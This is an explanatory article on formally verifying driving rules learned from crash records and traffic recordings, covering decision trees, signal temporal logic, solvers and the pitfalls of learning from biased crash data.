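# Formal verification of driving rules learned from data: guarantees, rare hazards and data drift

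## What a learned driving rule is and what can be proved about it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Chip makers and the aviation industry already rely on it, as *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes. Its application to learned driving rules is newer. These rules are if-then statements about driving whose conditions or thresholds an algorithm has set from data, either crash records (coded official entries that describe collisions after they happen) or recordings of ordinary traffic. They are intended to supervise a driving AI, the learned system that perceives, predicts or plans for an automated vehicle. A driving AI is usually too large for anyone to check by reading it, but a rule is short enough for people to read and prove things about.

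An example of a driving rule is "if the gap to the car ahead is under two seconds, brake", where the gap is the distance to that car divided by one's own speed. Engineers can get such a rule from law, physics or data, and the number in it will depend on which they choose.

Law is the most direct source. Under Rule 126 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official guidance for British drivers, drivers should leave a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least double that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. In the text reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, the minimum following distance is the car's current speed multiplied by a minimum time gap, which is listed in a table by speed. Other legal thresholds set penalties. *Safety distance*, a page on the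 Austrian government site oesterreich.gv.at, lists a recordable offence for gaps between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds and loss of the licence for at least six months below 0.2. The two-second gap recommended in Britain is ten times the gap below which Austrian drivers lose their licence, because the first is a standard for good driving and the second is a threshold for punishment. Anyone who learns a threshold from data has to decide which of these purposes it serves.

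To stop behind an obstacle, a driver needs a gap equal to the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking, and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. UKROEd's *Campaign urges drivers to use the two-second rule* puts the gap at 2.4 seconds (about 53 metres) at 50 mph and 3.1 seconds (96 metres) at 70 mph. Two seconds at 70 mph is only about 63 metres, so a driver who keeps the two-second rule is relying on the car ahead also needing some distance to stop. Fuller physical models, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, compute the gap from the reaction time and both cars' speeds and braking. *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules* (2019) expressed that model in the kind of logic described below and checked traffic scenarios against it.

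Deriving a rule from data looks like the most objective approach, but it needs the most care. According to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the 100-car study, an American project that recorded everyday driving, found that rear-end near-crashes cluster when the time to collision falls below two seconds, and many safety assessments now use that threshold. This differs from the two-second rule, which divides the distance between two cars by the speed of the car behind. Time to collision divides that distance by the speed at which the cars are closing. Two cars 15 metres apart, both doing 30 metres per second, have a gap of half a second but no defined time to collision, because the distance between them is not shrinking.

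Rules learned from recordings of ordinary traffic describe how people drove, which isn't necessarily how a car should drive. In *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming*, Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi (2021) learned rules from the movements of 5,678 vehicles on Interstate 80 in California, recorded on one congested afternoon in 2005. One of their formulas keeps the car below 37.93 feet per second and more than 25.12 feet behind the car in front, with two further conditions on its other neighbours. A car near that speed limit could follow about two thirds of a second behind the car in front and still comply. The researchers themselves say that their rules mimic a car stuck in dense traffic.

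### Trees, ensembles and temporal logic

Much of the work on learned rules uses decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of threshold questions and returns the answer stored at the leaf the input reaches. A small tree for following another car might first check whether the gap is under two seconds. If it isn't, the answer is "keep speed". If it is, the tree checks whether the road is wet, and the answer is "brake hard" if so and "brake gently" if not. Each path to a leaf is a rule, so this tree holds three, one of them being "if the gap is under two seconds and the road is wet, brake hard". The learning algorithm picks the questions and thresholds to separate the examples in the data as cleanly as it can. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so a complete tree always gives exactly one answer.

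A tree ensemble is many decision trees whose outputs are added or put to a vote. Urban and Miné explain that a random forest trains each tree independently on a random part of the inputs, and the trees then vote. Gradient boosting trains each new tree on the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than single trees but are much harder to read, because the answer depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8 to the power of 100 combinations, although most are contradictory and no input can produce them. Software can still check ensembles of about this size. Urban and Miné describe an approach that verified three properties of 100 trees, each at most three questions deep, and remained practical up to roughly 200 trees less than five questions deep.

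A tree of this kind judges a single moment. Many driving rules are about a stretch of time, and for those researchers use temporal logic, which adds words about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment of the stretch; "eventually" means that it holds at one moment at least. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, found that most researchers who formalise road rules prefer a version called signal temporal logic, which works on measured quantities such as speed. A speed limit in it reads

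G[0,T] (v(t) < v_max)

where G stands for "always", T is the length of the drive, v(t) is the car's speed at time t and v_max is the limit. An algorithm can learn the numbers in a formula whose shape a person has fixed, or it can learn the shape as well, as Pigozzi and colleagues' did.

Signal temporal logic gives a number as well as a yes or no. Researchers call this number robustness, but "margin" is a safer word, because for learned models robustness also means how far an input can change before the answer does. For a simple condition such as "the gap exceeds two seconds", the margin at one moment is the gap minus two seconds. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the stretch of time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. A positive margin means that the drive satisfies the formula, a negative margin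 means that it violates it, and a margin of zero could mean either.

The table works through five steps of an invented drive, in which the car brakes only at the fourth.

| Step | Gap (s) | Gap minus 2 | Braking (m/s²) | Braking minus 1 | Larger of the two margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
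| 5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 |

The margin of "always, the gap exceeds two seconds" is the smallest entry in the third column, −0.2, so the drive breaks that rule by 0.2 seconds. "Eventually, the gap exceeds 2.5 seconds" has a margin of 0.1, which comes from the first step. The opening rule becomes "always, if the gap is under two seconds, brake by at least 1 m/s²". Logicians read "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so the rule's margin at each step is the larger of the margins for "not A" and "B", shown in the last column. The margin of the whole rule is the smallest of these, 0.1, so the drive satisfies it. That minimum occurs at step 3, where the gap had fallen almost to two seconds and the car was not braking. The gap was too short at step 4, but the margin there is comfortable because the car braked.

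The example also mixes seconds with metres per second squared, so "larger" is a little arbitrary. Pigozzi and colleagues rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1 so that no quantity would count for more because of its range. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, see the margin as useful for legal wording that has no number in it, such as a "sufficient" distance. However, the margin measures distance from a threshold rather than danger, and being 0.2 seconds short matters more at 70 mph than at 20 mph.

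### Proof and testing

A test covers only the inputs tried. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 driving skills in simulation. For following another car, they chose 40 cases across several levels of risk and ran each three times, because the system does not always react the same way. It had no collisions and passed. This is good evidence about those 40 cases and ones much like them, but it does not establish what would happen at a different speed or with a later braking point. In a broader simulation of whole trips, the same software crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate.

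A proof covers every input of a model. For example, we can prove that the small tree above never answers "keep speed" when the gap is under one second. Only gaps of two seconds or more reach the "keep speed" leaf, so a gap under one second never does. This single comparison covers infinitely many possible gaps, on both wet and dry roads.

For larger rule sets, engineers use a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that none exists. They give it the rules and the negation of the property they want to prove, which here requires "gap at least two, and gap under one". No input can satisfy both conditions, so the property holds. If the solver does find an input, that input is a counterexample, a concrete case that breaks the property. For the claim "the tree brakes hard whenever the gap is under one second", the solver might return a gap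 of half a second on a dry road, where the tree brakes only gently. The engineer can then examine that case to decide whether the tree or the claim is wrong.

Moving vehicles need more than this, because their state changes continuously and other people influence it. One tool is the reachable set, which contains every state a modelled vehicle can reach from given starting states. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can speed up or slow down by at most 2 m/s² will be between 19 and 21 metres further on after one second. If a parked car stands 25 metres ahead, there is no collision within that second, whatever the driver does with the pedals. Mehdipour and colleagues describe this as the most popular way to verify automated vehicles. If no reachable state is unsafe, the proof is complete. Exact reachable sets are often too hard to compute, so programs compute a larger set that is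 sure to contain the real one. This can cause false alarms, when the larger set touches an obstacle that the real one would miss.

All these proofs require a model, whereas a test can run the actual driving software and cameras on a real car. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, verify highway manoeuvres by treating the road as a grid of cells through which vehicles move step by step. Their method can search all the permitted movements on that grid, but it can't prove anything about where a car sits within its cell, because the model leaves that out. Urban and Miné note more generally that model checking, which exhaustively explores a system's possible states, gives guarantees for the model and not for the original system. A decision tree is already a small mathematical object, so the solver can work on the tree itself rather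 than a separate model of it.

### The rule set, the road and the vehicle

Someone who claims to have "verified" a driving rule may mean any of three different things: that the rule set behaves as stated, that it is right about the road, or that the vehicle obeys it.

Formal verification can fully answer the question about behaviour, because the rules are finite and explicit, and a property of them is either true or false. Two minor issues remain, both of which engineers can check. As Urban and Miné note, certain tools reason about exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds, and the program in the car has to compute the same thing as the rules given to the solver.

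A proof cannot show whether learned rules are right about the road. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) learned temporal-logic formulas that predict unsafe drives in simulation, and ran an older learning method on the same data for comparison. The older method returned the formula "true", which classes every drive as safe. A solver would easily confirm that it does this, but the formula caught none of the unsafe drives. It was still correct on 83 percent of the test drives in one scenario and 94 percent in the other, because unsafe drives were rare.

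Given the reaction time and the braking strength of both cars, one can prove from physics that a certain gap prevents a collision. Such proofs are valuable, but they depend on assumptions about reaction time and braking strength that can be wrong, for example on ice or with worn tyres. The proof states these assumptions openly, so people can measure them, and they still need evidence that the assumptions hold on the road.

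Verification can establish whether a vehicle obeys the rules under a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, so the result is only as reliable as the model. Some of the proofs that Mehdipour and colleagues survey assume that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. As they point out, such proofs do not necessarily establish safety in mixed traffic, where human drivers may brake at any time. The model must also cover the sensors. Suppose a rule tells a car to brake when the gap falls below two seconds. If the car measures a gap of 2.1 seconds when the true gap is 1.8, it will not brake, even though the rule set is behaving as stated and two seconds may be the right threshold. Nesterini and colleagues worked on this problem. In one of their scenarios, a drive counted as safe if the true distance to the car ahead always stayed between two limits. The simulated car could not access that distance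 directly, so the researchers learned a substitute rule from quantities such as the number of black pixels in the camera image. Their combined rules caught on average 53 of the 69 unsafe test drives. The other 16 broke the distance rule without triggering the rule that the car could check.

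## Learning rules from crash records and driving recordings

Crash records are an obvious source of rules about danger, because the police fill them in for millions of collisions and many governments publish them. *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes* (Wang, Sprinkle and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few projects to learn rules from these records and then verify the result. The team searched the US government's data catalogue for "crash" and found 72 datasets, which they sorted into one federal group and ten states. They kept four states, Arizona, Maryland, New York and Washington, because of the size and format of their data.

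States describe the same crash in different words, so the researchers first converted the descriptions to common terms. They sorted collision types into 11 categories from a Massachusetts manual. Maryland's "Same Direction Rear End Left Turn" became "rear-end", while Arizona's "Left Turn" and "U Turn" both became "angle". This loses some detail, such as the difference between a left turn and a U-turn. Each state's model then used between 9 and 13 fields, such as weather, light, road surface and collision type, to predict whether the crash injured or killed anyone.

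For each state, the researchers trained twelve candidate decision trees, combining three maximum depths (three, four or five questions) with four settings for how many examples a branch needs before it can split again. They report using 20 percent of the data for training and 80 percent for testing, the reverse of the usual proportions. They also used the test data to choose the best tree, which left no unused data to check it. The published scores are therefore too high, though probably only slightly, since there were only twelve candidates.

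In the table, precision is the share of crashes the tree flagged as injurious that did cause injury. Recall is the share of injurious crashes that the tree flagged.

| State | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Injurious share of crashes | Accuracy of always answering "no injury" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 70.3% | 56.4% | 19.1% | 31% | 69.0% |
| Maryland | 66.0% | 56.4% | 38.5% | 37% | 62.7% |
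| New York | 75.1% | 84.5% | 20.7% | 30% | 70.0% |
| Washington | 77.8% | 77.2% | 28.9% | 28% | 72.1% |

We calculated the last two columns from the published scores. If s is the injurious share, r the recall and p the precision, the tree's error rate is s × (1 + r/p − 2r). For New York this gives 0.249 = s × 0.831, so s is 0.30.

The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with the last column. Arizona's tree is little more than one percentage point more accurate than a model that ignores its input. The trees also missed most crashes that caused injuries, including about four in five in Arizona and New York. Wang and colleagues also trained gradient-boosted ensembles, which did no better overall, with recall ranging from 17 percent in Arizona to 36 percent in Maryland.

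The New York tree produced three rules for predicting injury or death. In words, they are:

1. The record gives an action for a pedestrian or cyclist, such as crossing with a signal or being in the roadway.
2. That action is unknown, and the vehicle hit a cyclist.
3. That action is unknown, the event was anything other than hitting a cyclist, at least two vehicles took part, and the traffic control was anything other than a flashing light or none.

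The first two mostly reflect how little protection people outside cars have. Wang and colleagues interpret the third as a chaotic scene with more than two vehicles and no police officer in control. However, their printed formula also covers crashes with exactly two vehicles, and a police officer directing traffic is one of the controls that satisfy it. A solver asked for a case that satisfies the rule with an officer present would find this mismatch immediately.

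### Severity is different from risk

Every example in these data is a crash. The trees therefore estimate how likely a crash is to injure someone once it has happened, and they contain no information about how likely it is to happen. These two things can point in opposite directions. Take some invented numbers for dry and icy roads:

| | Dry | Icy |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
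| Injurious crashes | 30 | 10 |
| Injurious share of crashes | 30% | 10% |
| Injurious crashes per million trips | 30 | 100 |

A trip on an icy road is 3.3 times as likely to end in an injurious crash as a trip on a dry one, but ice looks safer in the crash records because only a tenth of icy crashes injure anyone, compared with three tenths of dry ones. The risk per trip is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash injures someone, which is 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003 on dry roads and 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 on icy ones. Crash records contain only the second factor, so a driving AI supervised by a rule learned from them might drive less cautiously on ice.

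Real records show the same pattern. Tefft (2016), in *Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Weather Conditions*, analysed police-reported crashes in the United States from 2010 to 2014. After adjustment for season, region, type of road and other factors, crashes on icy roads caused 19 percent fewer injuries and 29 percent fewer deaths per crash than those on dry roads. Tefft suggests that drivers may slow down on ice and so have milder crashes, or that ice may cause more crashes of every kind but especially minor ones. Tefft also warns that police data don't include how far people drive in each condition.

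Counting injuries by place and day gives a different result. *Effects of urbanisation and seasons on the relationship between frozen road conditions*, a South Korean study covering 2018 to 2021, found about a third more road injuries under frozen road conditions overall, and about twice as many under those conditions in autumn. If Koreans drive less when the roads freeze, the increase per trip is even larger.

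Even the effect of ice on crash severity is inconsistent. In *Impact of Driver's Age and Gender, Built Environment, and Road Conditions*, ice raised the odds that a crash would injure someone, while darkness lowered them. A rule learned from one set of crash records could therefore contradict a rule learned from another.

Crash records also omit many minor collisions. According to NYC Open Data's *Motor Vehicle Collisions*, police in New York City have to file a report only if someone is hurt or killed or there is at least $1,000 of damage. A car that nudges a cyclist and hurts nobody may never appear in the data. If the same gap exists across the state, it makes the first two New York rules look stronger than they are. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) describes a similar bias towards severe crashes in a federal database of investigated collisions, and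 proposes a statistical method to recover the missing minor ones.

Some learned rules describe how crashes are reported more than how cars are driven. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched crash reports from driver-assistance systems and driverless vehicles for if-then patterns. One rule it found was that if a report came from telematics, meaning data the car transmits itself, then the manufacturer was Tesla and there was no serious injury. This held for 96 percent of telematics reports. A car could not use this rule to avoid a crash, because the rule describes how Tesla learns about crashes.

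Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.3 million vehicle records from crashes in Ohio for *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection*. In *Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?*, Ji, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 899,273 occupants of crashed vehicles across the United States. Ji and Gao's team found that the odds of death or suspected serious injury were 2.34 times as high for people in vehicles at least 20 years old as for people in vehicles under five years old. Both datasets are large, but the studies model what happens to people in a crash, so neither can establish whether old cars crash more often.

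The remedy is exposure data, a measure of how much driving took place under each condition. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of 20 mph limits in London, sets out a suitable model. For each stretch of road in each month, the expected number of collisions μ is given by

log μ = α + γ + δ × Speed20 + log(Exposure)

where α is a constant for that stretch of road, γ is a constant for that month, and Speed20 is 1 if the limit is 20 mph and 0 otherwise. Without the logarithms, the expected number of collisions is the amount of traffic multiplied by a rate, and a 20 mph limit multiplies that rate by e to the power of δ. We can put ice in place of the speed limit and count the injurious crashes in the invented example. Ice then multiplies the rate by 3.3, so δ is about 1.2. A model of severity trained on the crash records alone would give ice a negative coefficient.

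Traffic counts are often missing too. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) estimates them from each road's attributes, but its estimates are too high for quiet roads and too low for busy ones. Dividing crashes by these estimates would make quiet roads look safer than they are.

Learning from trips also means that a tree needs to store crash rates in its leaves rather than majority answers. Only 40 of the 1.1 million invented trips end in an injurious crash, so a tree that separated icy trips from dry ones would still answer "safe" for both if each leaf gave the majority answer. Storing the rates, 30 and 100 per million, would preserve the difference.

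### Facts that come too late

Two of the New York rules depend on what the vehicle hit, and the third also depends on how many vehicles were involved. These facts are known only after a crash, when a police officer can record them. A runtime monitor, a program that checks rules while the vehicle drives, could therefore evaluate such a rule only after the crash the rule was meant to prevent.

All four states have this problem. Each state's best tree uses the type of collision. Washington's also uses the number of people in the crash, and Arizona's uses the driver's violation, which an officer assigns later. Before a crash, a car can readily observe only two of the six fields in New York's tree, the type of road and the traffic control. It can also detect what pedestrians are doing, but the record describes only the pedestrian in the collision, and the car can't identify that pedestrian in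 advance.

Newer work on automated vehicles has the same problem. In the injury model of *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), the strongest input for predicting no injury or minor injury was how the other party in the crash was moving. This input is not defined before a crash, when there may be a dozen road users nearby and none of them is yet the other party.

Another objection is statistical. *Evidence Over Ideology* warns that the numbers of vehicles and casualties are results of a collision, and that the speed limit may affect both. If lower speeds make pile-ups rarer, and pile-ups injure more people than other crashes, a model that compares only crashes with the same number of vehicles would miss part of the benefit of lower speeds.

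The remedy is to use only inputs that could be available to a car before a crash, such as weather, light, road surface, type of junction and speed limit. Ji and colleagues also left the manner of collision, rollover and extent of damage out of their main model, though their reason was statistical. These factors may be part of how a vehicle's age affects injury. Facts from after the crash can still be used as the outcome to predict. For example, an algorithm could learn which combinations of road and light tend to precede head-on collisions.

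Removing the later fields will probably make the predictions worse, and the trees' recall was already low even with them. The inputs from all four states also lack the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed and the rate of braking, so no algorithm could have learned "if the gap is under two seconds, brake" from them.

### Categories stored as numbers

Wang and colleagues stored categories as numbers. For traffic control in New York, a flashing light is 0, no control is 1, an officer is 2, a railway crossing is 3, and so on up to 9 for a work area. The order is roughly alphabetical. A decision tree treats these codes like any other number and splits them at a threshold.

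The third New York rule applies to codes 2 to 9, which is what a single threshold between 1 and 2 would produce. It groups flashing lights with no control at all, and officers with work areas. This grouping may have some merit, but a single threshold can produce only nine of the 511 ways to divide ten categories into two groups, and which nine depends on how the categories are numbered.

The effect also appears in the codes for what the vehicle hit. A cyclist has code 0, the first in the list, so one threshold separates cyclists from everything else. A pedestrian has code 5, between motor vehicles and trains, so isolating pedestrians takes two thresholds. The tree is at most five questions deep, and the second threshold uses up one of them. As a result, there is a rule for cyclists but none for pedestrians. If a single car hits a pedestrian whose action is recorded as unknown, the crash satisfies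 none of the three New York rules.

The usual remedy is to give each category its own yes-or-no field, so that the tree can split on whether there was a stop sign. Some learning algorithms can instead search groups of categories directly. Quantities such as the number of vehicles can stay as numbers. "Unknown" also needs to be separate from "not applicable". Wang and colleagues interpret an unknown pedestrian action as meaning that no pedestrian or cyclist was there, even though their third rule explicitly includes collisions with pedestrians. The numbering also affects their later robustness measurements, because a change from code 1 to code 2 counts as smaller than one from code 1 to code 9.

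### Learning from correct driving

Unlike crash records, recordings of traffic contain plenty of ordinary driving and very few crashes. Researchers have used them to learn several kinds of rules, including decision trees that predict where another driver is heading and controllers that follow the car ahead. Many automated cars plan in two stages, in which one program proposes several possible paths and another scores them and picks the best. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns the scoring rules in temporal logic from nuPlan, a collection of driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

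FLoRA builds its rules from predicates, which are small tests of the situation or the plan. Each returns a number between −1 and 1 that works like the margin in signal temporal logic. It has 63 predicates for conditions, such as whether the car is approaching a stop sign, and 20 for actions, such as whether the plan stays comfortable. The researchers designed them with help from a language model and checked them by hand.

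The comfort predicate sets separate limits on acceleration forwards, backwards, left and right. It subtracts the plan's highest acceleration in each direction from the limit for that direction, takes the smallest result and maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose the limit to the left is 0.9 m/s² and a plan reaches 1.2 m/s² in that direction while staying within the other limits. The smallest result is −0.3, and the predicate returns about −0.29. Because this value is negative, the plan counts as uncomfortable.

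FLoRA learns both the limits and how to combine the predicates. It has three kinds of layer. The first applies "always" or "eventually" to each predicate, or leaves it unchanged. The second forms every possible pair (3,403 with all 83 predicates), negates either member where that helps, and joins the two with "and" or "or". The last joins the pairs into one formula.

Training works by small adjustments, but a formula can't change gradually from "and" to "or", so FLoRA gives each option a weight and blends their values. If "and" has 70 percent of the weight and a value of 0.2, and "or" has a value of 0.6, the result is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. After training, the program keeps the option with more weight at each point and simplifies the formula into if-then rules. A proof about these rules doesn't automatically hold for the blend, so anyone who verifies the rules has to make sure that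 the car uses them instead of the blend.

The paper contains a logical error of the kind that verification is good at catching. Its proof that the structure can express "if A and B, then C" joins "not A, or C" to "not B, or C" with "and", which gives "if A or B, then C" instead. The two formulas disagree when A is true and B and C are false. Joining the parts with "or" gives the intended rule. The error does not necessarily affect the experiments, but it is a good reason to check the trained formula rather than rely on the design.

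### Replacing the bad examples

A program that learns only from correct driving can learn a rule that is always true, such as "the car is in its lane or it isn't", because its task is to find a formula that gives every recorded drive a high score. FLoRA discourages such formulas by making two small changes after each batch of examples. It moves every threshold in the direction that lowers the score, and it adds weight to "and" in the final layer. In the researchers' example, a rule that lets a car change lanes if it is in a lane or at a safe distance turns into one that requires both. The safe distance might also grow from one metre to two. Once a rule starts to reject recorded drives, training on those drives counteracts the changes.

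Xiong and colleagues tested these pressures on scenes of one car following another. When they switched off either one, every learned rule was trivial. With both at the chosen settings, no rule was trivial, but training took 37 passes through the data, up from 11.

The thresholds should therefore be close to the extremes of what the recorded drivers did. This works well for comfort. The learned acceleration limits were 1.1 m/s² forwards, 1.05 backwards, 0.9 left and 0.95 right, all slightly stricter than the limits from a study of passengers. It works less well for safety, because the extremes of normal driving may be far short of the point where danger begins, or well past it if drivers habitually follow too closely.

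The limits also vary between training runs. For acceleration to the right, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.51, more than half the limit itself. Xiong and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between places, such as Boston's narrow streets and the wide boulevards of Las Vegas. But if all five runs used the same recordings, these differences can't fully explain the variation between runs. Anyone writing a proof would have to specify which run's limits it covers.

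Three rules appeared in almost every run:

- The car always stays in the drivable area.
- If the time to collision is always safe, the plan is always comfortable.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it eventually overtakes.

The comfort rule is sensible because it leaves the car free to brake hard to avoid a collision. The overtaking rule is more doubtful because it reflects drivers' habit of speeding while overtaking, which is illegal in most places. Where the recordings contained little overtaking, FLoRA sometimes learned a plain speed limit instead.

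### Results in simulation

Xiong and colleagues tested the rules in closed-loop simulation, where the car's choices affect what happens next. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. When the other vehicles simply replayed their recorded movements, the learned rules scored 0.92, an existing set of expert rules 0.90 and a neural network 0.79. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, the scores were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.81.

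The results for the nine types of scene are more mixed. With replayed traffic, the learned rules scored higher than the expert rules in five types, tied in two and scored lower in two. With reacting traffic, they scored higher in six, tied in two and scored lower in one, which was scenes near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users (0.87 against 0.89). These counts follow the paper's table, because its text swaps the two settings. A rule set can improve its combined score through progress or comfort while becoming less safe, so a better score doesn't establish that the car has fewer collisions.

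The biggest reservation about FLoRA is that both training and testing used the other cars' actual movements for the next four seconds, taken from the recordings. A car on the road has to predict these movements. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and is predicted to keep that speed, but brakes at 6 m/s², after two seconds it will be 12 metres closer than predicted. A plan with a safe time to collision in the simulation may therefore not have one on the road.

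Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that FLoRA can only find relationships among the predicates people supply. If nobody has written a predicate for a child partly hidden behind a parked van, for example, FLoRA cannot learn a rule about that hazard, however much driving data it has.

### Adding examples of what to avoid

Matching examples may limit a threshold on only one side, and even a few non-matching examples can limit it on the other. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) presents Quivr, a system that learns to find driving patterns in traffic-camera video from a handful of matching and non-matching examples. In a simple case from the paper, a car that should match drives at speed 0.5 and then 0.8, and one that should not match drives at 0.9 and then 0.6. Suppose the pattern is "speed at least a, then speed at least b". The first car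 requires a to be at most 0.5 and b at most 0.8. The second car meets the condition on a, so b must be above 0.6 to exclude it.

Quivr keeps the whole range of thresholds that fit the examples, and prompts the user to label more cases when several patterns remain possible. This helps verification because an engineer can see how much of a rule the data determine and how much is a choice.

Learning only from supposedly good examples is also risky when some are wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on artificial data. Methods that assumed every example was correct often learned false temporal relationships or missed real ones. A method that allowed for uncertainty recovered parts of the true relationships in five of six cases.

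Automated cars are also starting to provide examples of bad driving. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes how to train a planner's scoring stage on cases where a human took over from the system. A takeover is evidence that the human disliked what the car was doing, but people also take over needlessly or too late.

The table compares the main sources of data for learned driving rules.

| Source | What it can teach | What it omits |
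|---|---|---|
| Police crash records | Which recorded crashes injure people | Trips without a crash, many minor crashes, and the gaps and speeds just before impact |
| Crash records combined with traffic volumes | How often crashes happen for a given amount of traffic | What each driver did; the volumes are often estimates |
| Crash reports from automated vehicles | The circumstances in which these vehicles crash | Distance driven without a crash; companies collect reports differently |
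| Recordings of ordinary driving, such as nuPlan | Normal gaps, speeds and accelerations, and how they depend on the situation | Nearly all crashes, and whether normal driving is safe |
| Long-term recordings that include near-crashes, such as the 100-car study | What happens in the seconds before a conflict, and how often conflicts occur | Enough severe crashes to learn from |
| Traffic-camera video with labelled examples | Specific manoeuvres, with thresholds bounded on both sides | Anything out of the camera's view, and patterns nobody thought to label |
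| Human takeovers of automated cars | Situations in which a person rejected the car's behaviour | What would have happened without the takeover |

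## Checking a rule set for gaps, contradictions and unexpected answers

Engineers can check the logic of a rule set without knowing what data it came from. They translate the rules into constraints and use a solver to search for an input that violates the property they want to prove.

### Turning a tree into logic

Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), in *GRIT*, give each node of a tree a variable that is true if the input reaches that node and false if it doesn't. Take the small tree for following another car, which asks whether the gap is under two seconds and, if so, whether the road is wet. With invented braking rates, its constraints are:

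- start = true
- close = start and (gap < 2)
- keep = start and not (gap < 2)
- hard = close and wet
- gentle = close and not wet
- if keep, then braking = 0
- if gentle, then braking = 2 m/s²
- if hard, then braking = 6 m/s²

Suppose we want to prove that the tree never brakes harder than 4 m/s² on a dry road. We add the constraints "braking > 4" and "not wet". Only the "hard" leaf brakes that strongly, and an input reaches it only if the road is wet, so the constraints contradict each other and the property holds. Now suppose we want to prove the same limit for all gaps of at least one second. A gap of 1.5 seconds on a wet road satisfies every constraint and gives braking of 6 m/s², so this property fails.

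For an ensemble, each tree has its own variables, and another constraint adds up their outputs. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked an ensemble of 100 trees in much the same way. The ensemble, trained on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. It classified 82.5 percent of the test sites correctly but violated all four properties that Kumar checked.

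One of these properties was that the model should not predict sliding where the shaking is weak and the nearest free face, such as a river bank, is more than 2.5 km away. Kumar first ran the model on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violations. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid had missed it because the faulty region was about five metres wide and neighbouring grid points were about 16 metres apart. A driving rule could be wrong over a similarly narrow range, for example at gaps between 1.98 and 2 seconds, and every car that slowly closed on another would pass through that range.

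### How gaps and contradictions get in

The constraints also explain why a complete tree has no gaps or contradictions. At each branch, one child's variable is "parent and condition" and the other's is "parent and not condition", so if the parent is true, exactly one child is true. Because this holds at every branch from the root down, every input reaches exactly one leaf. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) includes this property in its definition of a decision tree, which requires that the leaves' regions never overlap and together fill the input space.

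This assumes that every input has a value. If a lorry hides the oncoming lane, a test of the oncoming car's speed has no result. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) describes *GRIT*'s successor, OGRIT, which solves this by first checking whether the value is available. Its training algorithm allows a test of oncoming speed only below a node confirming that nothing blocks the view.

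A decision tree's rules can develop gaps or contradictions when people edit them. If only the rules that predict danger are kept, some inputs no longer satisfy any rule. Merging rules from two regions can make them contradict each other. Suppose the rules learned in a city require braking at gaps under two seconds, and those learned on motorways require it at gaps under three. If the merged set has no condition on the type of road, a gap of 2.5 seconds satisfies both the city rule for "keep speed" and the motorway rule for "brake".

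Editing rules by hand can leave some cases uncovered or make rules contradict each other. If an engineer changes the threshold in the two braking rules from 2 seconds to 1.5 but forgets to update the "keep speed" rule, no rule covers time gaps between 1.5 and 2 seconds. If the engineer changes it to 2.5 instead, the rules give two different answers for time gaps between 2 and 2.5 seconds.

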